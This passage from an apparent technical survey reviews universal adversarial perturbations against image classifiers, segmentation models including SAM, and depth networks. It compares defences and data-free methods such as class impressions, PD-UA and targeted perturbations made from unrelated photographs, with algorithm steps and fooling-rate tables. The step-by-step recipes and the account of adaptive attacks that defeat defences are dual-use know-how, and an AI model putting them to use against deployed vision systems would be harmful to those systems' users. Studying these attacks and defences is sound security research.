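FCN-Alex is built on AlexNet, DL-RN101 on the 101-layer ResNet, and the other two on VGG-16. As in classification, the shallowest network was the easiest to fool. The results for three of the four networks contradict Mopuri and colleagues' claim that fooling increases steadily as the attacker uses more knowledge of the data. On DL-VGG, for instance, 10,582 training photographs gave a weaker pattern than noise did. The selection with less background did much better, which supports the researchers' view that training on the full set had produced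 a pattern that mainly disturbed background.

The range-prior pattern cut mean IoU, measured against the true maps, from 46.2% to 10.4% for FCN-Alex and from 74.9% to 58.7% for DL-RN101. Random noise lowered FCN-Alex's score by only half a percentage point, although its generalised fooling rate was 14%. The noise had evidently moved pixels from one wrong category to another, or corrected about as many as it made wrong.

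Those networks are now old, and current segmentation models work differently. Meta's Segment Anything models (SAM) outline whatever a user indicates with a click, a box or a rough mask, and the newest version, SAM3, also accepts the name of a concept. A universal perturbation has to work whichever prompt the user gives. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) computes one for SAM2 by dividing each video frame into regions and giving each region a random prompt. The attack distorts the features within each frame and disrupts their consistency between frames. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) targets SAM3's decision on whether the named concept is in the picture. In *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026), a pattern computed with mask prompts alone lowered SAM3's score under click prompts to 7.1 out of 100 on a standard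 set of videos. Prompted models are therefore also vulnerable to a fixed pattern, though these attacks use objectives designed for the models rather than a general activation loss.

#### Depth estimation

A depth network estimates how far away each point in a picture is. Mopuri and colleagues attacked two versions of one such network, Monodepth, trained on the KITTI collection of driving scenes. They believed theirs was the first universal attack on networks that output quantities instead of categories. They tested on 697 images, and their scores included the typical error in metres (the root mean square error) and the share of pixels whose estimated depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

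| Input | ResNet50 version: error | Pixels within 1.25 | VGG version: error | Pixels within 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 5.55 | 82.9% | 5.93 | 80.3% |
| Random pattern | 5.58 | 82.7% | 5.95 | 80.0% |
| GD-UAP, no prior | 6.60 | 68.8% | 6.63 | 70.4% |
| GD-UAP, range prior | 9.06 | 46.0% | 6.99 | 65.8% |
| GD-UAP, training photographs | 10.98 | 70.8% | 10.59 | 71.4% |

For comparison, always predicting the average depth from the training set gives an error of 8.10 and puts 63.8% of pixels within a factor of 1.25. The ResNet50 version did worse than this baseline on both scores with the range-prior pattern.

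Which pattern is stronger depends on the score. The range-prior pattern spoiled the distance estimates at more pixels, but the pattern computed with photographs caused much larger errors at the pixels it affected. In the researchers' example pictures, the photograph-based pattern often made the network miss a nearby object and report a great distance in its place. On the ResNet50 version, the range-prior pattern has the higher generalised fooling rate for the 1.25 score, at 47.6% against 24.3%, but that rate alone does not reflect the other pattern's larger errors.

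### Defences and what they cost

A defender can alter every incoming image to try to destroy the pattern. Mopuri and colleagues tested ten such treatments on GoogLeNet and also measured its accuracy on clean images after each one. The table shows some of the results, in per cent. The last row is a defence designed for universal perturbations.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate: no prior | Range prior | Training photographs | DeepFool-based |
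|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.74 | 58.62 | 71.44 | 83.54 | 78.5 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 67.50 | 35.66 | 51.22 | 61.38 | 42.62 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 64.16 | 29.34 | 41.84 | 44.62 | 31.40 |
| Gaussian blur | 58.12 | 25.80 | 35.62 | 32.66 | 32.78 |
| Bilateral filter | 60.28 | 17.06 | 21.50 | 22.34 | 22.74 |
| Perturbation Rectifying Network | 68.90 | 31.34 | 46.60 | 52.50 | 21.35 |

JPEG compression discards fine detail. A bilateral filter blurs each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, which smooths surfaces and keeps edges. The filter was the most effective treatment against GD-UAP, but it lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy on unperturbed images by 9.5 points. On the other five networks, it left the range-prior fooling rate between 25% and 36% and reduced accuracy by 10% to 18% of its original value.

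JPEG compression protected some networks far less than it protected GoogLeNet. At quality 50, the range-prior pattern still fooled VGG-F on 77.5% of images, and the reported rates for VGG-19 and ResNet-152 are identical with and without compression. The match looks like a copying error, but JPEG may really have had no effect on ResNet-152. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2019) also found no net benefit from JPEG on that network, though it tested DeepFool-based patterns.

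*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017) introduced the Perturbation Rectifying Network, a small network that repairs an image before it reaches the classifier. During training, the classifier's weights stay fixed, and the repair network learns to produce images that the classifier labels the same way as the clean originals. A separate detector examines what the repair removed, and the classifier receives the repaired image only if the detector finds signs of a perturbation.

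For each norm, Akhtar and colleagues trained the repair network on 20 DeepFool-based patterns and 230 synthetic ones made by mixing those 20. They tested it on five new DeepFool-based patterns, added to about half of the test images. With the full defence, GoogLeNet kept 96.4% of its clean accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 10. However, they did not test it on patterns from any other algorithm.

The defence was much weaker against GD-UAP. It cut the fooling rate of the DeepFool-based perturbations by almost three quarters, from 78.5% to 21.35%, but that of GD-UAP with the range prior by only about a third, from 71.44% to 46.60%. Mopuri and colleagues attributed this to the defence's narrow training.

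Borkar and colleagues found the same weakness on ResNet-152. They measured accuracy on a set in which half the images were perturbed, then divided it by accuracy on clean images. A network that fails on every perturbed image therefore still scores about 50%. The Perturbation Rectifying Network raised this score from 67.0% to 83.4% against DeepFool-based patterns, but only from 72.6% to 77.7% against GD-UAP.

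Narrow training can't be the whole reason, though, because the defence by Borkar and colleagues was also trained only on DeepFool-based patterns and still reached 91.4% against GD-UAP. It adds small units to up to six layers of the classifier. These units restore the activations of the half of the filters with the largest weights, which a perturbation can disturb most. Repairing features may carry over to new patterns better than repairing pixels does.

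The GD-UAP patterns in these tests were all made without taking the defence into account, and an attacker who knows about a defence can often get round it. When Borkar and colleagues let the DeepFool-based algorithm use the gradients of the Perturbation Rectifying Network, it fooled the protected CaffeNet on 87% of images. After they trained their own defence further on attacks aimed at it, the highest fooling rate against it was 42%. Akhtar and colleagues had foreseen the problem and advised keeping the rectifying network secret. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, researchers also got round several defences against ordinary adversarial examples shortly after a leading conference accepted them in 2018.

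### Why stronger activations cause errors

One explanation would be that the network is roughly linear. If $f(x)$ stands for the output of the last convolutional layer, linearity would mean that

$$f(x+v) \approx f(x) + f(v).$$

If the network were linear, a pattern $v$ would add the same disturbance, $f(v)$, to every photograph $x$, so a pattern that produced a strong response on its own would disturb all of them. On VGG-16, however, the size of $f(v)$ was correlated with the size of the actual change, $f(x+v)-f(x)$, but not equal to it. Mopuri and colleagues concluded that the network isn't linear in this sense and that their method exploits the correlation instead.

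The disturbance grows with depth, and placing noise or photographs behind the pattern during the optimisation makes it larger still. Its size relative to the undisturbed signal is

$$\frac{\|l_i(x+v)-l_i(x)\|_2}{\|l_i(x)\|_2}.$$

At the input to the final layer, this ratio was 0.87 with no prior (a fooling rate of 45%), 1.14 with the range prior (63%) and 3.17 with training photographs (78%). For random noise, the paper reports a ratio of only 0.0006 and a fooling rate of 8.6%. That ratio seems too small, because a shift of 0.06% could hardly change the label on one image in twelve.

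The direction of the change matters as well as its size, and the activation loss does not control the direction. For example, doubling every value at the input to the final layer would be a relative change of 1 but would leave the order of the labels almost unchanged.

If networks are fooled because their layers pass on and enlarge a disturbance, limiting this growth should make them harder to fool. If layer $i$ can enlarge a change by at most a factor $K_i$, the whole network can enlarge it by at most the product of all the $K_i$. The researchers tested a hybrid network whose first layers are a fixed "scattering transform" with a factor of at most 1. Patterns from VGG-13 and ResNet-18 fooled it on 25% to 39% of images. On average, these rates were about 12 percentage points lower than those for the ordinary network in each comparison. The researchers did not compute patterns on the hybrid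 network itself because the gradient of the scattering transform is hard to obtain, so its resistance to a white-box attack is unknown.

### Is it still data-free?

GD-UAP is not data-free when it uses training photographs in the background, and Mopuri and colleagues don't call it that. They do use the term for the range prior, which consists of the range of pixel values and the mean of the training images. The range, 0 to 255, is the same for ordinary digital images in general. The mean does come from the training set, but it contains very little information, and an attacker who can run the network probably has it already. Users of VGG networks, for example, are supposed to subtract the training mean from every image.

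Definitions of "data-free" differ on whether a method may use even this much information. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, another 2018 paper on data-free attacks, counts a method as data-free if it uses no data samples, so a method that uses Gaussian noise qualifies. Using the training mean would violate the stricter definition by Lee and colleagues, although they list GD-UAP among the data-free methods.

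The 1,000 PASCAL VOC photographs are harder to justify in a data-free method, because they are real images and every variant of GD-UAP, including the one with no prior, uses them to choose the final pattern. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes data-independent methods as using no dataset to generate the perturbation, and on a strict reading this step does not fit that description.

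As with Fast Feature Fool, the check can do little to shape the pattern itself. The researchers also used the same settings for all three tasks and all the priors, rather than tuning the method to each case. For segmentation they took the 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, and for depth estimation from Places-205, whose pictures are not limited to driving scenes. But they never ran GD-UAP without the check, or with noise images in place of the photographs, so its fooling rates apply to an attacker who has a network, a few statistics and 1,000 unrelated pictures.

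## Substitute images drawn from the network, and patterns that raise its uncertainty (2018–19)

GD-UAP's noise images contain nothing for a network to recognise, so training on them prepares a pattern poorly for changing the label of a photograph. Two later methods tried to extract more information from the network, still without training photographs. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018) used the weights to make artificial images that the network confidently assigns to a class, then computed patterns that change those labels. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Prior Driven Uncertainty Approximation* (PD-UA), Liu, Ji and colleagues (2019) kept the activation approach but added random dropout and started from a texture instead of noise. The artificial images gave higher fooling rates than PD-UA on all five networks that both papers tested.

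### Class impressions

Mopuri, Uppala and Babu treat a network's weights as its memory of the training images. The first stage of their method turns this memory back into images:

1. Choose a class $c$, and draw a target confidence at random between 55% and 99%.
2. Start with noise, every pixel value drawn evenly from 0 to 255.
3. Change the pixels, using the Adam optimiser, so that the logit $z_c(x)$ rises.
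4. During the optimisation, rotate the image by up to 5°, rescale it by a few per cent, crop it, shift its colours and add noise between −10 and 10.
5. Stop when the network's probability for class $c$ reaches the target.

The result is a class impression, an image with fragments of the object scattered across it at various angles. It doesn't look like a photograph. Different starting noise gives different impressions of the same class. The researchers made ten for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, for a total of 10,000, the same as the number of photographs in the DeepFool-based experiments. The varying confidence targets imitate the mixture of easy and difficult pictures in a real dataset.

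Step 3 raises the logit rather than the probability because a probability can rise without the image looking any more like its class. If three labels have logits of 5, 4 and 4, the first has a probability of 58%. Lowering the other two logits to 1 raises that probability to 96%, although the first logit is still 5.

The noise in step 4 has the same range as the usual perturbation budget. An impression that keeps its class under this noise is a better test of a universal perturbation, because random noise of the same size will rarely change its label.

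### The generator and its loss

The second stage uses the class impressions to train a generator, a small network that turns ten random numbers into a pattern. Its five deconvolution layers build the pattern at increasing resolution. A final function limits every value to the range from −1 to 1, and the result is multiplied by 10, which keeps the pattern within the ℓ∞ budget. This limit applies to each value separately, although Chaubey and colleagues and *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* list the method under the ℓ1 norm. Training changes only the generator's weights, not the classifier's.

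The first part of the loss, the fooling loss, is

$$L_f = -\log\big(1 - p_c(x+v)\big),$$

where $x$ is a class impression, $v$ a generated pattern and $c$ the label that the network gives to $x$ alone. The loss is 4.6 when the network still assigns $c$ a probability of 99%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 10%. Its derivative with respect to the logit $z_c$ is simply $p_c(x+v)$. Images that the network still classifies confidently therefore have the most influence, and images that the pattern already fools have almost none. The DeepFool-based algorithm gets a similar effect by skipping the images it has fooled. The loss also levels off at zero, so it does not need the cap that Shafahi and colleagues put on theirs.

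With this loss alone, the generator could ignore its random input and produce the same strong pattern every time. A diversity loss discourages that. For each class impression, the researchers generate two patterns and compare the network's probabilities for the two perturbed images:

$$L_d = -\sum_{x} d\big(p(x+v_1),\, p(x+v_2)\big), \qquad \text{Loss} = L_f + \lambda L_d, \quad \lambda = 1.$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two lists of probabilities are proportional and 1 when they have no label in common. The diversity loss therefore rewards patterns that lead to different wrong labels, whether or not the patterns look different. On VGG-F, 95% of the predictions under ten generated patterns fell on 212 labels, compared with 173 for the DeepFool-based algorithm. Some labels still dominate, because the test images are spread evenly over 1,000 classes and most of the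 predictions fall on far fewer.

Once trained, the generator produces a new pattern in a single pass, so adversarial training takes less computation, but it was still ineffective. After the network trained for two epochs on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images, the fooling rate fell from 75.3% to 62.5%. A generator retrained against the new network reached 68.7%, and further rounds did not make the network significantly more robust.

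The generator is probably not the reason for the method's success. *Comparative Evaluation* tested several losses both with a generator and with direct optimisation, and found no significant difference between the resulting patterns. Zhang and colleagues consider the need for a generator a drawback.

### Compared with real photographs

The class-impression paper has no experiment that isolates the effect of the artificial images, but an earlier paper from the same group comes close to providing one. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, trained almost the same generator, with almost the same losses, on 10,000 real ImageNet photographs. The table gives fooling rates in per cent. "Others" is the average over the other five networks:

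| Source network | Class impressions: source | Class impressions: others | NAG: source | NAG: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 92.4 | 54.2 | 94.1 | 60.3 |
| CaffeNet | 89.0 | 55.3 | 96.4 | 60.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 75.3 | 55.2 | 90.4 | 62.0 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | 57.3 | 77.6 | 64.2 |
| VGG-19 | 72.8 | 62.4 | 83.8 | 71.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.7 | 52.3 | 87.2 | 58.0 |
| Average | 77.0 | 56.1 | 88.3 | 62.6 |

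Later tables list the CaffeNet result, 89.04%, under AlexNet. For VGG-19, the paper gives 72.84% in one table and 69.45% in another. The second figure is also the rate at which the VGG-19 pattern fools VGG-16, so it is probably a copying error.

The method improved on the activation losses. Across the five networks in the 2017 experiments, class impressions raised the average white-box fooling rate from Fast Feature Fool's 62% to 80%. The average transfer rate among those networks rose from 41% to 59%, compared with 50% for GD-UAP with noise. The largest white-box gain over GD-UAP with noise was on ResNet-152, from 37.3% to 60.7%.

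### Do the artificial images overfit their network?

Lee and colleagues object that images optimised on one network overfit it, so patterns computed from them transfer poorly to other networks. An attacker who relies on transfer would then gain little from class impressions. If overfitting were the main weakness, patterns computed from class impressions should nearly match NAG's on the source network but fall far behind on others.

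Replacing photographs with class impressions lowers the fooling rate by 11 points on the source network but only 6.5 points on the others. When ResNet-152 is the source, the rate falls by 27 points on ResNet-152 and 6 points on the others, so most of the gain from real photographs there applies only to ResNet-152 itself. Patterns from class impressions also transfer slightly better than DeepFool-based patterns computed from real photographs, which average a 52% fooling rate over the same pairs of networks.

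The survey by Zhang and colleagues also compares methods with VGG-19 as the source network. A 2020 method that uses unrelated photographs fools VGG-19 on 92.5% of images, far more often than the class-impression patterns do. However, its patterns fool GoogLeNet on only 39.8% of images and ResNet-152 on 35.4%, compared with 68.8% and 51.7% for the class-impression patterns.

Relying on a single network does make the patterns somewhat less effective against other networks. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu also made impressions that raised the average logit of a class across CaffeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and trained one generator against all three. Its patterns fooled the remaining three networks on 68.5% of images, compared with 52% to 61% for generators trained against one network. But the joint generator differed in its loss as well as its images, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from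 the images.

### Data Impressions (2021)

A class impression aims at a single class, but a network's answer to a real photograph usually spreads some probability over similar classes. Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2021), in *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models*, built this into the artificial images. They first estimated how similar two classes are from the weight vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$ that lead to their logits:

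$$C(i,j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|_2\,\|w_j\|_2}.$$

For each class, they took its similarity to every class, rescaled these values to run from 0 to 1, and used them as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. Each draw from this distribution is a list of positive numbers that add up to 1, so it can serve as a set of class probabilities. A draw for "cat" might give 70% to "cat" and most of the rest to "dog", but would seldom give much to "airplane". To make each substitute image, called a data impression, they then optimised noise until the network's probabilities matched the draw.

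Nayak and colleagues trained the 2018 generator on both kinds of image and measured these fooling rates:

| Dataset and network | Class impressions | Data impressions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 90.2% | 94.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 91.3% | 96.4% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 91.1% | 96.5% |

All three datasets have ten classes of about equal size, so a pattern that made an accurate network give every image the same label would fool it on about 90% of images. The class-impression patterns do about that well. The data-impression patterns do better, so they must also change the labels of many images from the dominant class. The paper has no ImageNet test of these patterns, so it is unclear whether the advantage carries over to 1,000 classes.

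Data impressions can also be used to train a small network to imitate a larger one, which gives a rough idea of how much information they lack. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way reached 69.6% accuracy with 40,000 data impressions, compared with 80.1% with the 50,000 real training images.

Nayak and colleagues also present a proof that class impressions are a special case of data impressions, in which nearly all the probability goes to one class. The relationship is approximate, because the proof treats raising a logit as equivalent to raising the corresponding probability, which holds only if the other logits stay fixed. The 2018 method raised the logit because one can rise without the other.

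### Uncertainty as a target

Liu and colleagues start from the idea that a perturbation fools a network by making its predictions less certain. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is about the weights, since different sets of weights may fit the training images equally well but give different predictions for a new one. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, and they treat it as a property of the task that stays much the same from input to input.

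The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is Monte Carlo dropout. One switches off a random selection of units, runs the same input through the network, repeats this several times and sees how much the predictions vary. Liu and colleagues had no photographs to put in, and they did not trust the network's predictions for a bare pattern. They therefore measured activations in the convolutional layers instead:

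$$U(v) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\big(\|f_{ij}(v)\|_2\; z_{ij}^{t}\big).$$

$f_{ij}(v)$ is the output of filter $j$ in layer $i$ when the pattern is the only input. The random number $z_{ij}^t$ is 0 if dropout switches the filter off in run $t$ and 1 otherwise. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so the sum presumably leaves out the filters that are off. The experiments used a dropout probability of 0.1 and $T = 10$ runs. Making $U$ small makes the activations large, which the researchers equate with high uncertainty.

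In practice this is another activation loss. It doesn't measure how certain the network is of any label, and the main experiments measure only whether the perturbation fools the network. One useful difference from GD-UAP's loss is that each filter has its own logarithm, so strengthening weak filters improves the loss most, whereas GD-UAP pushes hardest on the units that already respond most. The researchers argue that exciting all the filters at once activates many for the same concept, and that dropout reduces this redundancy. But dropout seems to matter little, since they describe results with ordinary dropout or none as comparable.

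### Starting from a texture

For the aleatoric part, Liu and colleagues drew on earlier evidence that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. They replaced the random starting pattern with a regular arrangement of circles, which VGG-16 labels "honeycomb" with 100% confidence. An extra term in the loss keeps the pattern's texture close to the original. It compares Gram matrices,

$$G_{ij}(v) = \sum_k F_{ik}(v)\,F_{jk}(v),$$

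where $F_{ik}$ is the activation of filter $i$ at position $k$. An entry is large if two filters respond strongly in the same places, wherever those places are, so the matrix describes texture and ignores layout. The researchers took the activations from one layer of VGG-16, apparently whichever network they attacked. An attack on ResNet-50 would then need the weights of two networks.

They also changed the optimiser so that, at each step, it splits the gradient into three levels of detail, smooths each level and adds them back together. This favours broad shapes over fine detail.

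The next table shows each contribution separately, with no noise or photographs in the background. Rates are in per cent, and the GD-UAP figures come from the researchers' own reruns. The paper calls the last network "ResNet-150".

| Network | GD-UAP | Texture alone, not optimised | New loss, random start | GD-UAP with texture | Full PD-UA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 86.0 | 46.4 | 87.8 | 86.5 | 90.1 |
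| GoogLeNet | 51.6 | 40.7 | 61.4 | 58.4 | 67.1 |
| VGG-16 | 45.5 | 43.7 | 48.5 | 51.6 | 53.1 |
| VGG-19 | 40.7 | 43.6 | 41.7 | 46.8 | 49.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 23.0 | 38.9 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 28.9 | 24.1 | 32.9 | 50.4 | 53.5 |

The circles fool VGG-19 more often than GD-UAP's optimised pattern does, without any computation on that network.

Adding the texture to GD-UAP raises the fooling rate by 11.5 points on average, and by more than 20 on the two ResNets. The new uncertainty-based loss, together with the new optimiser, adds only 3.8 points, so most of the gain comes from the texture. The paper reports the improvement from the loss and optimiser as 7.68%, which does not match the average difference in its table.

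The starting pattern can be computed from a network instead of chosen by hand. A pattern computed on the small VGG-F network led to a rate of 59.3% on ResNet-50, and one derived from GoogLeNet's gradients led to 63.3%, compared with 64.6% for the circles and 38.9% for a random start. Very deep networks therefore seem to require some visible structure at the start. The choice of texture still matters, because eight textures made of circles, lines, squares and other shapes gave rates from 45.8% to 65.8% on ResNet-50. The researchers used such comparisons to choose the texture, apparently on the same ImageNet validation images used for the final scores, so the best rate on ResNet-50 may be slightly too high.

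Smoothing the gradient also helps. Replacing the smoothing filter with one that favours fine detail lowered the fooling rate from 65.8% to 49.5% on ResNet-50, but by only 3.4 points on VGG-16.

### Noise and photographs behind the texture

PD-UA can also place GD-UAP's noise images behind the pattern. This raised its fooling rate from 53.1% to 70.7% on VGG-16 and from 49.0% to 65.0% on VGG-19, but lowered it from 53.5% to 46.4% on ResNet-152. In later comparisons, Zhang and colleagues list the rates without noise, while Lee and colleagues list the rates with noise for the VGG networks and ResNet-152 and the rate without noise for GoogLeNet.

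The gain over GD-UAP on VGG-19 is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues report 52.7% for GD-UAP with noise, 12 points below their own method. The original GD-UAP paper reported 64.7%, which would reduce the lead to 0.3 points.

In a supplement to the PD-UA paper, replacing the noise with 49 real training images raised PD-UA's fooling rate by 6 to 8 points, to 76.6% on VGG-16 and 73.3% on VGG-19. GD-UAP with the same images reached 72.8% and 67.6%. The supplement also demonstrates perturbed pictures fooling a phone's image-recognition app, but it uses only six chosen photographs and gives no fooling rate.

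### What each method takes from the weights

Class impressions are generated using the whole network, including the last layer, whose weights distinguish between classes. They give the attacker substitute images for every class, which can then be used to optimise a perturbation to change the network's labels. PD-UA uses only the convolutional layers and learns patterns that activate them. Its most useful component, the texture, came from outside the attacked network, from earlier research and trial and error.

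Class impressions gave a higher white-box fooling rate than the better PD-UA variant on each of the five shared networks. The lead ranges from 0.9 points on VGG-16 to 8.2 on GoogLeNet. It is larger in transfer, where patterns computed on VGG-16 from class impressions fool VGG-F, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 on an average of 57% of images, compared with 42% for PD-UA's. Those PD-UA patterns were computed without background noise, and adding it might have narrowed the gap.

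The class-impression method can also more plausibly be called data-free than PD-UA. Its paper mentions no photographs before the final test, though it doesn't explain how the researchers decided when to stop training the generator. NAG used 1,000 held-out images for that decision. Liu and colleagues tracked PD-UA's progress on photographs from another dataset, such as PASCAL VOC, and used the mean of the training set in their noise images.

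## Random source images and targeted perturbations (2020)

The class-impression method makes its substitute images from the network's own weights. Ordinary photographs are easier to get, but the DeepFool-based algorithm had done badly with photographs from a dataset other than the one the network was trained on. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) made such photographs work by pushing every one towards a single label chosen in advance. With photographs from COCO, their perturbations caused networks to assign the chosen label to 47% to 75% of ImageNet test images, depending on the network, and changed the label of 77% to 92%. The researchers say they were the first to make a targeted universal perturbation without the original training images.

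### Correlating the logits

The method grew out of a test of how much the photograph and the pattern each contribute to the network's output. Zhang and colleagues treat the full list of logits, not just the highest one, as a description of what the network detects. They compute the logits for the photograph alone, for the pattern alone and for the two added together. The Pearson correlation coefficient then measures how closely the combined logits follow those of each part:

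$$r(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

Here $\bar a$ is the mean of list $a$. The coefficient is 1 if the two lists rise and fall exactly together, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls.

Take a network with only four labels:

| Input | Cat | Dog | Bus | Sea lion | Correlation with the combined logits |
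|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph alone | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Pattern alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Both together | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The photograph's logits differ from their mean by (2, 0, −1, −1), and the combined logits differ from theirs by (−0.5, −1.5, −0.5, 2.5). The products add up to −3, and dividing by $\sqrt{6}\times 3 \approx 7.35$ gives a correlation of −0.41. For the pattern, the products add up to 7, which gives 0.95. The pattern therefore accounts for nearly all of the output. The combined logits are not the sum of the two upper rows, because the network isn't linear.

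To check the measure, the researchers added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 ImageNet pairs and had VGG-19 classify the sums. For 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these cases it was the photograph with the higher correlation. For the other 555 pairs, the network chose a new label, and the two correlations were closer together. The measure therefore predicts the label well when one input clearly dominates, which happened in fewer than half of the pairs.

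In *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020), the researchers apply the test to three photographs, each on a different network. Each cell shows the photograph's correlation with the combined logits, followed by that of whatever they added to it:

| Added to the photograph | Lorikeet, VGG-19 | Space shuttle, ResNet-152 | Water tower, AlexNet |
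|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Universal, no target | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Single-image, targeted | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
| Single-image, no target | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |

When random noise is added to a photograph, the photograph still determines the network's output, but a targeted universal perturbation determines the output itself, even though it is far weaker than the photograph in pixel values. The researchers concluded that a universal perturbation contains its own features, which the network responds to as it would to part of an object, and that the photograph acts as noise to them. The effect is weaker for untargeted universal perturbations.

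With ordinary single-image perturbations, by contrast, the perturbed photograph's logits largely resemble the original's and have little relation to the perturbation's own, yet the label still changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with the photograph it was made for. They concede that their test assumes the two inputs are independent, and that a perturbation computed from a photograph is not independent of it.

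The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the targeted universal perturbations in the table gave their label a probability of almost 100%, whereas the targeted single-image ones gave theirs 7% to 12%, just enough to rank first. A weaker attack leaves more of the photograph's logits intact. One label can also account for much of a correlation over 1,000 labels. If the target's logit were 100 above the rest in both lists, and the other logits were unrelated between the lists with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation would still be about 0.7.

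The pattern fails on some photographs. VGG-19 still labelled one picture "pineapple" after the researchers added the sea-lion pattern, and the logits for the combined image had a correlation of 0.85 with those for the photograph and 0.28 with those for the pattern. The same picture also dominated a photograph of a jeep when the two were combined. Such differences between photographs would explain why no universal perturbation fools a network on every image.

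### A loss that raises one logit

If the photographs are only a background, then any varied set of them should do, as long as the pattern learns to produce the target label in spite of them. The loss for one photograph $x$ and target label $t$ is

$$L(v) = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+v) - z_t(x+v),\; -\kappa\Big), \qquad \kappa = 10.$$

The inner maximum is the logit of the strongest rival label. If the rival's logit is 15 and the target's is 12, the loss is 3. The loss falls as the target's logit rises to 25, where it leads by 10 and the target's probability is about 22,000 times the rival's. Beyond that, the loss stays at −10 and the photograph contributes nothing to the gradient, so the next step depends only on photographs where the target leads by less than 10.

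The optimiser could also reduce the loss by lowering the rival class's logit. For a picture of a terrier, this would weaken the network's response to terriers, which helps little on a picture of a viaduct. Raising the logit of the target class, "sea lion", helps on both pictures. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the rival's logit only to decide when to stop, and leave it out of the gradient.

They compared four losses for the target "sea lion", with five runs on each of five networks. The results for the chosen loss are identical to those listed elsewhere for COCO, so the comparison evidently used unrelated photographs. These are averages over the networks, in per cent:

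| Loss | Fooling rate | Targeted fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Target logit alone, no limit | 84.5 | 65.0 |
| Clamped, rival in the gradient | 84.1 | 68.5 |
| Clamped, rival left out | 86.2 | 66.7 |

Leaving the rival out raised the ordinary fooling rate on all five networks, but it lowered the targeted rate on three of them and lowered the average targeted rate by almost 2 points. The researchers had argued that this choice would strengthen the target's features, which should have helped the targeted rate most. All four losses work, and the differences between them are small.

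The algorithm itself is short:

1. Start with an empty pattern, $v = 0$.
2. Draw 32 photographs at random from the unrelated dataset and add the pattern to each.
3. Compute the average gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern.
4. Update the pattern with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.005 for pixel values between 0 and 1. This moves each value by about 1.3 on the 0–255 scale.
5. Rescale the pattern to the budget: $v \leftarrow \varepsilon\, v/\|v\|_\infty$, with $\varepsilon = 10$ on the 0–255 scale.
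6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the pattern has had 1,000 updates.

Step 5 scales the whole pattern where other methods clip each value, so it leaves more of the budget unused.

The photographs need no labels, and the attacker needs no validation set to choose among candidate patterns, because the number of steps is fixed.

### Results with unrelated photographs

The researchers computed patterns for eight target labels (sea lion, barometer, swing, pickelhaube, fig, combination lock, hand-held computer and rock python) and tested them on ImageNet. Besides COCO and Pascal VOC, they used Places365, a large collection of scenes. Each cell shows the average targeted fooling rate, followed by the ordinary fooling rate of the same patterns, in per cent:

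| Photographs | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6 / 89.9 | 59.9 / 77.7 | 75.0 / 92.5 | 71.6 / 91.6 | 66.3 / 80.8 |
| COCO | 47.2 / 89.9 | 59.8 / 76.8 | 75.1 / 92.2 | 68.8 / 91.6 | 65.7 / 79.9 |
| Pascal VOC | 46.9 / 88.9 | 58.9 / 76.7 | 74.7 / 92.2 | 68.8 / 90.5 | 65.2 / 79.1 |
| Places365 | 42.6 / 90.0 | 60.0 / 76.4 | 73.4 / 92.1 | 64.5 / 91.5 | 62.5 / 78.0 |

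The targeted rate, averaged over the networks, is 64.3% with ImageNet photographs, 63.3% with COCO, 62.9% with Pascal VOC and 60.6% with Places365. Places365 is the fairest test of unrelated images, since the subjects of COCO and Pascal VOC overlap with ImageNet's, and its rate is less than 4 points below ImageNet's.

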